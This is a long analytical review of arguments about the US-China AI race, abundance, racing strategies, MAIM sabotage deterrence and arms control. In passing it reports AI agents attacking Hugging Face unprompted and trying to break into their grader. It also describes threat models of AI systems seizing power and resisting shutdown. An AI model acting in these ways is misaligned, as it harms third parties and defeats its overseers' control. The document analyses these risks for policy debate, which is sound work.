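Amodei's hopeful essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives plenty a smaller part in keeping the peace. He expects that in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, AI systems will run experiments and invent methods as biologists do, and he hopes that perhaps half of the resulting health benefits will reach even the poorest countries in that time. But he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace or democracy in the way that it favours health. He calls the historical link between development and peace very loose. He notes that people at the start of the twentieth century were wrong to think they had put war behind them, as were American policymakers who later expected trade to make China more liberal.

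He therefore wants democracies to use plenty as a bargaining tool. A coalition of them would take the lead in AI and use it to gain military superiority, while offering a share of the benefits to every country that supported the coalition. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. The coalition's adversaries would become increasingly isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same terms.

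In Drexler's scheme, the prospect of plenty persuades both sides not to race. Amodei's coalition races first and promises to share the benefits afterwards. That promise can win over rivals only if they believe it, and they have reason to doubt it because the coalition will soon have a military lead that would let it refuse to share.

Amodei has since written more warily about whether governments can manage the transition. In January 2026 he called it deeply unclear whether political and social systems were mature enough for the power they were about to receive. That June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Governments this slow would struggle to prepare as Drexler asks.

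In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with good governance people could then in theory have anything else. He proposes first solving the alignment problem, which means making sure that AI systems reliably act on what people want over the long term. He would then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and keep any person, company or country from holding too much of it.

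Altman does not discuss war between states. If his plan succeeded, no government would have a large lead for others to fear. But until superintelligence became widely available, rivals would have reason to fear whoever controlled it. Equal access would also be dangerous if Treder was right that a war between equally equipped sides would last longer and kill more people. Altman also expects people to want new things as they grow richer, which makes wealth less likely to satisfy them in the way Drexler hopes.

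Even enthusiasts for growth criticised Altman's essay. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in a newsletter that favours rapid progress, pointed out that he is not a disinterested observer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but objected that he was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

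### Helping enemies to make a deal

Rivals who would both gain from an agreement often fail to reach one. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could remove some of the obstacles. Like Drexler, they think that leaders who understood how much they stood to gain might care more about enlarging the total than about their share of it. They add that people with more to lose will give up more to avoid a catastrophe, and they cite evidence that rising incomes make war less likely, though the evidence on wealth and war is mixed.

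Secrecy blocks some agreements. A country might be willing to prove that its missiles could survive an attack, but not if the proof would reveal where they are. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that each side could send an AI delegate that knew its secrets. The delegates would negotiate, report only the agreed terms and forget everything else. Other systems could monitor compliance without exposing unrelated information. Nearly every large country would probably prefer that nobody made biological weapons, for example, but such a ban is very hard to check today.

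AI might also ease the commitment problem, which makes a rising state's promises hard to believe. If machines did most of that state's fighting, it might be able to design them to be incapable of breaking a treaty and let its rivals verify the design. Or both sides could have a third party's "treaty bots" enforce the treaty. Either arrangement would remove one of the main motives for preventive war. But each side would have to be sure that the machines it had inspected were the ones in service and that its rival had no hidden second army.

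Commitment devices can also do harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a state could irrevocably commit to retaliating against an attack even if retaliation would hurt it too, and that two states might be unable to escape a treaty they both regret. They also think new technology could favour reckless groups that threaten mass death to extort others.

The tools might also arrive too late. If the Cuban missile crisis had happened ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the decisions, believed that a choice made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, MacAskill (2026) proposes that countries which verifiably pause AI development send delegates to draft treaties before differences in national power become irreversible. One subject of the treaties would be who governs the resources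 that the new technology unlocks.

Those resources complicate Drexler's case, because countries could race to claim the plenty itself. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the first country to reach the energy and minerals of the solar system could come to dominate all the others without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer. This would be a Pareto-preferred change in material terms, but it would leave the other countries at the leader's mercy, so they would have good reason to try to stop it while they still could.

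### Could output grow a thousandfold?

Drexler's argument rests largely on the size of the gain. Economists in this debate usually define explosive growth as the world economy growing by 30 per cent a year, about ten times its usual rate. At that pace, output would double every two to three years and rise a thousandfold in about 26 years.

Such forecasts use a standard equation, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), in which Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, A is the level of technology, and α measures how strongly output responds to capital. When α is below 1, doubling the machines without adding workers less than doubles output. If AI and robots could do all the work, labour would drop out of the equation and α could rise to 1. Doubling the machines would then double output, part of which would go into building more machines, and growth would no longer depend on the number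 of workers.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, objects that this result fails if α is even slightly below 1, because diminishing returns eventually slow growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose forecasts it criticises, reply that a larger economy also produces more ideas. Using an estimate of 0.32 for the returns to research, they get explosive growth with α as low as 0.68, because the two numbers still add up to 1. FAI doubts that the 0.32 would hold as research effort multiplied. In the United States, research productivity has halved about every thirteen years.

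MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a 600-fold increase in research effort over a decade would produce a century's worth of technological progress, even though ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, the research effort of AI systems grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches that of human researchers. That leaves a wide margin for error, provided that AI reaches that level and keeps improving at roughly the assumed rate.

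Faster research alone would not deliver Drexler's thousandfold gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that a century of technological progress might more than double average incomes. If the total doubled, grabbing would be worth the risk at any chance of failure below 46 per cent. For much larger gains, they rely on an "industrial explosion", in which robots mine materials and build factories, power plants and more robots. Altman describes the same loop, starting with a million humanoid robots made in the ordinary way. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could then double every few years or even every few months. A thousandfold rise takes ten doublings, which would take ten years if output doubled every year, or thirty if it doubled every three years.

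A shortage of energy would not prevent the early doublings. People produce energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, so they could produce a hundred times as much by capturing the light that falls on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts. A thousandfold increase would need about a tenth of the sunlight reaching the Earth, unless machines became more efficient or people collected energy in space.

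Amodei expects more friction, because cells grow at their own speed, laws and habits change slowly, and some systems are too chaotic for any intelligence to predict. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20 per cent a year, double the rate several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century. That would make them about six times richer in a decade, which is enormous by past standards but far short of a thousandfold. In the illustrative game, a sixfold rise leaves grabbing worthwhile if the chance of failure is below about 25 per cent.

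The think tank's other main objection concerns what people would do with the output. Suppose a pizzeria could repeatedly double its production. Its customers would soon tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and better ways of making pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers. As some goods become almost free, spending shifts to things that are still hard to automate, and those things come to limit growth. People also have only 24 hours a day in which to consume. FAI expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time, and it struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 per cent a year. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, but that progress doesn't resolve the objections about demand and bottlenecks.

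Demand limits the production of consumer goods more than the production of weapons. A family has no use for a thousand cars, but a frightened government could use almost any number of drones or interceptors. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a far larger industrial base could build far larger nuclear arsenals. If factories multiply quickly while household incomes only double or triple, governments would have the means for an enormous arms race without the huge gains in income that were supposed to discourage them from fighting.

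## The case for reaching the technology first

One response to the danger of an enormous arms race is for a single state or coalition to get so far ahead that nobody could challenge it, and then share the wealth on its own terms. People who favour this approach accept that the weapons are dangerous and care about who gets them first. They don't expect abundance to make anyone less likely to fight.

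### A lead with room to spare

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in June 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his book-length series *Situational Awareness*. According to Lawfare, he argued that AGI would arrive as soon as 2027. He argued that AI systems would then take over AI research and, about a year later, would have produced systems vastly more capable than people.

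Those systems would speed up every kind of research, including research on weapons. *AGI as National Security*, a reader's notes on the series, estimates that they could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the Gulf War, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years brought total dominance. A lead in superintelligence would count for far more, and might even neutralise nuclear deterrents with the help of advanced sensor networks and drone swarms. Gubrud had warned against taking the Gulf War as a guide.

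Aschenbrenner thought the United States could lose its lead. China could find the computing power and algorithms to compete, or it could steal the results. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, has the system itself, so one theft could erase an advantage that took years to build. It would also make American safety efforts largely irrelevant, since the thief need not take the same precautions. If China reached superintelligence first, the result might be a totalitarian world regime that nobody could ever remove, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum. That is why he wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake.

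The last step is that the lead must be long enough to leave time for safety work. Aschenbrenner thought that keeping superhuman AI under control was hard but probably solvable, and that solving it would take time. A state two years ahead could spend one of those years on safety and still finish first, which a two-month lead would not allow. He therefore wanted much tighter security at AI companies. He also expected the US government to run its own project by about 2027 or 2028, with a sane chain of command, a coalition of democracies around it and a regime to stop the technology spreading.

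*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review, found his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He expected governments to guard the technology closely, but they made commercial deals and loosened export controls. The review also concluded that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems weakened the case for his optimism about safety. Lawfare noted that he had money at stake, since he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

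### Spending the lead on caution

In 2024 Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to take the lead in AI. Two years later he also wanted them to use that lead to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

Amodei gave two reasons. First, since about that summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and they also tried to break into the program that was grading their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

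He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models show the faults researchers need to understand, and he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Companies would keep training models during that time.

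Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banking has a precedent in supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
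2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

A lead matters because a slowdown in AI development must not let China overtake democracies. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect models better against theft, and curb unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The wider the lead, the more democracies can slow down for the sake of caution without losing it.

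The American lead looks too small for his purpose. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones. If China kept advancing at the same speed, a slowdown that set the United States back a year would give China the lead.

ChinaTalk argues, however, that China would probably not keep the same speed, because its companies save effort by distilling American models and adopting methods that American laboratories have already proved. Without that help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. But delaying releases does not slow the work inside the laboratories, so it does less for Amodei's purpose than limits on computing power or on the use of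 AI in AI research. ChinaTalk predicts that such limits would shrink the American lead but not eliminate it. That forecast depends on how much of China's progress comes from following American companies, which is hard to measure from outside.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but objects to who is proposing the rules. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that everyone slow down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never shows how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, since factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter.

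Amodei returned to the subject in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He conceded that a company that stays ahead also speeds up the whole field. But he rejected a halt because he believed that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that careful developers can make it safe. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its principles. He now wanted laws that would require audits and embedded evaluators and set speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement.

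### Shortening the uncertain years

The political scientist Sarah Kreps favours speed for a different reason, and her argument does not require anyone to win by a wide margin. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, she says she thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are, and so assume the worst. Like Gubrud, she takes the early nuclear age, with its repeated crises, as a precedent.

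Kreps also expects AGI to be useful in a crisis. A government could use it to forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade, or what sanctions would do to both economies. Several governments and companies could run their own simulations under shared rules, without revealing their systems, and their forecasts might converge enough to give diplomats a common starting point.

The case for speed depends on how haste affects the yearly risk of war. If that risk is 1 per cent, cutting a twenty-year wait to ten years lowers the total risk from about 18 per cent to just under 10 per cent. But if haste doubles the yearly risk to 2 per cent, the total over ten years is still about 18 per cent.

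Kreps assumes that governments can see enough of one another's progress to keep their expectations realistic, for example by tracking computing power and energy use. But a race gives each government a reason to hide its progress. She acknowledges that a state that discloses its progress while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage, and she hopes that small, checkable steps will avoid this problem. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, as Miles Brundage predicts in the same collection, there is a shorter period of uncertainty to remove and less time to build the shared simulations. A forecasting system that only one side owned could also help that side plan a successful attack.

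### What Washington and Beijing have said

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The following month Katzke and Futerman (2024) observed in *The Manhattan Trap* that this idea had not yet had much influence on policy. Most people in Washington instead wanted a general technological lead over China, which has to be maintained year after year, whereas a race for a decisive weapon ends once one side has it.

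The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and called victory imperative for the United States and its allies. But the plan also endorsed models whose weights anyone may download, as Kreps points out. A government would be unlikely to encourage companies to release models this way if it thought it was racing for a weapon that would end all rivalry.

David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI, explained the hurry by saying the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Trump answered Amodei's proposal in September 2026 by stressing the importance of staying ahead of China and using his slogan about winning AI. Yet at the end of that month the White House issued a voluntary accord on superintelligence, which Amodei said advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.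 The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies that plan as the origin of American fears of losing an AI race, and describes how US companies fed those fears while seeking military contracts and lighter regulation. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

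China's actions do not look much like a race for superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence of one in China's public rhetoric, investment or concentration of resources. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing. The Transformer article adds little independent support, because it draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. Most leading Chinese companies also let anyone download their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

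This evidence cannot rule out a secret project or a change of policy. It also does little to address the worry behind Sacks's remark, because a country six months behind will get each new system about six months later, whether or not its government thinks it is racing.

The Chinese side sees the American proposals as an attempt to hold China down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to curb China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and expect it to negotiate. He grants that Amodei's arguments for export controls may be sound. But Chinese officials can see that Amodei's third step asks for China's cooperation while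 the export controls he supports aim to keep it behind.

### When the prize defeats the winner

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who want to race and argue that they imply racing would be disastrous. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, since rivals would keep pace with gradual progress. A nuclear-armed rival that expected such a leap would see the leader's project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished.

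They see three ways to avoid such an attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might hide its project, but data centres, supply chains and researchers are hard to conceal. Or the rival might hold off because it thought it could still win, but then the contest would be close and the leader would have no spare time for safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because the wide lead that was supposed to leave time for caution also gives a rival the strongest reason to strike.

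The second danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that is doing things they never intended. Unlike a nuclear missile, which stays in its silo until somebody launches it, a superintelligent military system would have to plan and act on its own, because much of its military value would come from that ability. Its designers would have to give it the right goals, and it might still learn a distorted version of them in training. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so the system might gather power and resist being switched off. If it were strong enough to overpower every army in the world, its owners' army could not stop it.

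Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely engineers are, in general, to lose control of the technology. They argue that anyone who expects it to give a decisive advantage should think loss of control more likely than other people do. The sudden leap in capability that puts one side far ahead could also defeat its engineers' safeguards, since methods that control one system may fail on another that is many times more capable, and there would be little time to invent new ones. Competition also draws money and staff away from safety research.

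Even an obedient system could ruin the country that built it. Whoever gave it orders, perhaps a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over fellow citizens as well as foreigners, and could carry out a coup. Aschenbrenner hoped to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" of the US constitution. Katzke and Futerman reply that checks and balances work only while nobody can overpower everyone else, and that a secret, hurried project escapes public scrutiny. Amodei's evaluators would reduce the secrecy, but they would check how companies build AI, which would not stop a government from misusing it.

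A government might see all this and race anyway. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States puts the risk of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction. It will then build, because building carries the lower risk of disaster. It would hold back only if it thought China's chance of building was below 10 per cent. To someone who cares mainly about human survival, holding back looks safer. If a Chinese system were just as likely to escape control, holding back would mean a 2 per cent chance of extinction, compared with 10 per cent for building.

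### Whether the likely winner gains

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a bad choice even for the state most likely to win. They list five ways advanced AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm. It could seize power, or a small group could use an obedient system to rule the world. A rival could start a preventive war. Repeated disruptions could make society collapse, or people could gradually hand so much power to machines that they could not take it back. Making AI do what its owners intend would prevent only the first. Preventing the others would also need laws and treaties, which take time that a race does not allow.

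Supporters of racing argue that safety researchers need powerful models, both to study and to help with the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree. But if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Safety tests also lose much of their value if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, since being one step ahead might not be enough, and rivals could steal models or sabotage data centres before the lead grew.

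Supporters usually describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The table compares that view with two others. The middle columns rate how good each outcome is for a state, and the last column follows from those ratings if the state's choice does not affect its rival's.

| View | Both hold back | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race | Racing is the better choice |
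|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Always |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Unless the rival is certain to hold back |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | If the rival's chance of holding back is below 11% |

Katzke and Futerman call their version a trust dilemma. Each state would rather hold back if the other does, so a modest amount of trust is enough to prevent a race. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers for the middle row, a state with any doubt about its rival would still do better by racing, although they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice.

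Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a state's choice affects what its rival does. If racing would make the rival certain to race, holding back is the better choice as long as it leaves more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will hold back too. That fraction is illustrative, because they mean their numbers to show only the order of preference. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race whatever happens, because they think no real state fits that description. A government that acts as if China were such a rival may cause China to race.

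## The case for mutual restraint, by threat or by agreement

A government that doubts anyone can win the race safely may settle for making sure that nobody wins it. It can threaten to wreck any project that would give a rival a decisive advantage, or it can agree with its rivals that they will all stop before gaining such an advantage, and check that they do. Both approaches require it to know a good deal about what the others are building.

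### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known plan for restraint by threat is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang had told Trump two months earlier that America must win the AI war. Under their plan, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that bids for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

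Hendrycks and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, expect rivals to see such a project as a threat to their survival, whether or not its owner keeps control of it, and to want to stop it before it succeeds. They hope to turn that impulse into an orderly threat that discourages anyone from attempting one.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM calls for disrupting a project before its owner has attacked anyone, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think sabotage is feasible because data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years, and most AI companies guard their systems poorly. Fixing these weaknesses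 would take so much time and money that the project might fall behind its rivals.

They most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research that runs without people and could set off an intelligence explosion. A state that saw a rival approaching this point would respond in steps:

1. Covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run.
2. Open cyberattacks on the project.
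3. Physical attacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* extends the list to assassinating leading researchers and, at the extreme, exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the United States.

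For the threat to keep the peace, each side must see how far the other's project has got. Both must have a rough idea of what would provoke an attack and how severe it would be, so that nobody mistakes a small act of sabotage for the start of a war. The projects must also stay easy to damage. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres far from cities and military bases, and should do without the highest level of cybersecurity, so that a rival could look inside and intervene without missiles. Aschenbrenner wanted the highest level of security, because weak security also lets thieves copy the model.

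### What nuclear deterrence has that MAIM lacks

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list the features they think make nuclear deterrence reliable and argue that MAIM lacks most of them. The table lists their main objections alongside Hendrycks and Khoja's answers.

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear weapons | Objection to MAIM | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear line | Everyone recognises a nuclear strike | AI improves in small steps | Fully automated AI research is a line, and vague threats can also deter |
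| Visibility | Defenders can see missiles coming | A state may hide its project, or rivals may misjudge it | Spying helps now, and inspections could help later |
| A known attacker | The victim knows whom to hit back | Cyberattacks are hard to trace | Sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it |
| A blow that works | Retaliation would almost certainly get through | Developers can rebuild or move their work | Protecting a project costs time and slows it down |
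| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments think of AI this way | Analysts already see the danger, and norms will change |

The answer about unknown attackers creates a problem for the escalation ladder. Anonymous sabotage may ruin a rival's training run, but the rival cannot learn from the attack whose line it has crossed or what will happen if it carries on. The rival may blame an accident or the wrong country.

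Vague threats are also less suited to AI development than to cyberattacks on a power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that nobody has used a cyberattack to shut down the American grid, although nobody knows exactly how the United States would respond. But shutting down a grid is a rare and obvious act, whereas AI companies improve their systems all the time, so a vague threat against going too far could cover their ordinary work.

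In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis focuses on which AI advances should trigger sabotage. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. He thinks fully automated AI research would be too late a trigger, because some people expect the leap from there to superintelligence to take only days or weeks. An earlier trigger is hard to define, since a model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at AI research, and developers can extend its abilities after training. He also finds the argument about inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but Abecassis objects that a state cannot threaten to punish a violation that only inspectors could detect.

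Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. If it turned out to be faster, states could use their inspections to enforce an earlier limit.

### Delay or defeat

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers who discover a sabotaged training run can return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both teams kept going at a slower pace.

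A threat only to sabotage a project may be too weak to deter a government pursuing a very large prize. Suppose the government values dominance at 100 and the project costs 5, whether or not it succeeds. If the government would lose only the project to sabotage, trying is worthwhile unless the sabotage is at least 95 per cent certain to work. If a failed attempt also brings wider attacks that do damage equal to 100, the government should hold back once the chance of failure passes 47.5 per cent. A threat of wider punishment therefore deters more, but carrying it out could start the war that everyone wants to avoid.

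Delaying the leader's AI may still be useful, because rivals fear the gap between it and their own. If Chinese models are about six months behind, as ChinaTalk estimated, setting the leader back six months could close the gap. But the saboteur would have to strike again each time the gap reopened.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, had raised similar doubts in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They argued that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having rivals destroy it, so it might as well try. Mazarr summarises their other objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Spies could hardly supply information reliable enough to justify a war. In this "hair-trigger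 balance of AI terror", each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. They add that a threat can help even if it does not stop the project. A government that expects sabotage must spend money on protection, and it may choose slower methods that alarm its rivals less. If it armours its data centres and refuses to talk, its rivals learn something about its intentions. This is a fair defence of clear rules, but a less convincing one of planning attacks on another country's data centres in peacetime, because that country may discover the plans and misread them.

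Delaney estimates how likely such threats and attacks are to restrain the United States. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The figures are rough personal judgements, and raising each to 80 per cent would double the result. He thinks even a successful standoff might not last without a way to verify that neither side was secretly breaking out of it.

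### Protecting the projects instead

Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its own projects harder to destroy. In what he calls Resilient Equilibrium, both countries would gather as much information as possible about each other's progress and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. They would also protect their power grids, computer networks and hospitals against attacks that use AI. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's confidence that its forces would survive a first strike.

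In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make the AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. But protection is expensive, and the owner pays for it in advance. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that an AI industry has many targets, so an enemy can attack whichever one is unprotected.

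Protecting AI projects could also make the threats more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if the projects became highly resistant to hackers and saboteurs, a state could stop one only with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore consider heavy protection a drastic escalation, while Mazarr considers it calming.

Who is right depends largely on how AI advances. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no single month would give one country power over the other. A state could then leave its rival's data centres alone without much fear. If progress came in a sudden leap, one state might gain a decisive advantage in a data centre too well protected for the others to stop it.

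### The American offer of 1946

Governments have tried to forestall an arms race by agreement before. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. Its central idea, taken from *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, was that an international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead directly to a bomb, from uranium mines to large reactors, and license safer work to national governments. Any country that had its own uranium plant would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to judge what the plant was for.

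Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls, and the veto would stay. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent the plan never took effect.

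Either sequence of steps would have left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop work on its own bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have given up their weapons before they could check what the Soviet Union, a closed country with a huge army, was doing. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb project in August 1945, and inspectors would have found it. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any version.

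### Why arms control is rare

Weapons are expensive, so two rivals could often save money by agreeing to keep the same military balance with fewer of them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why rivals seldom do this. An agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but that much inspection may also show an enemy where and how to attack.

Suppose a country becomes dangerously exposed once inspectors can see 50 per cent of its military activity. If they need to see 30 per cent to catch cheating, any level of inspection between the two will work. But if they need to see 70 per cent, no level will work, however much both governments want to disarm. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which satellites could count without anyone entering the other country's bases. Limiting the quality of guidance systems would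 have required much closer inspection.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of their cases. UN inspectors searched the country for forbidden weapons, and American intelligence used their work to learn about the forces that protected Saddam Hussein. American and British aircraft bombed some of those forces in December 1998, so even a government with no forbidden weapons could still have feared such inspectors.

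To check whether a data centre was training a forbidden model, inspectors might have to see its code, its customers' data and the model itself. They would also learn the building's layout and weak points. Under MAIM, some of that exposure is desirable because it keeps the project vulnerable. If Coe and Vaynman are right, governments would probably refuse it for that same reason.

### AI in the dead zone

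Vaynman developed the argument further with Tristan Volpe in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues. They ask how easily inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear technology is comparatively easy to control because it needs visible plants and is a small part of industry. AI's military and civilian versions are often identical, and companies and armies use it widely. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to find a violation.

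They would therefore leave AI in general alone and make its military uses recognisable. A cartel of leading states and companies would set common standards, such as watermarks that inspectors could verify, special hardware or particular safety procedures for military systems. Governments might encourage companies to join by paying more for approved products, giving them resources to comply, and shutting others out of lucrative markets.

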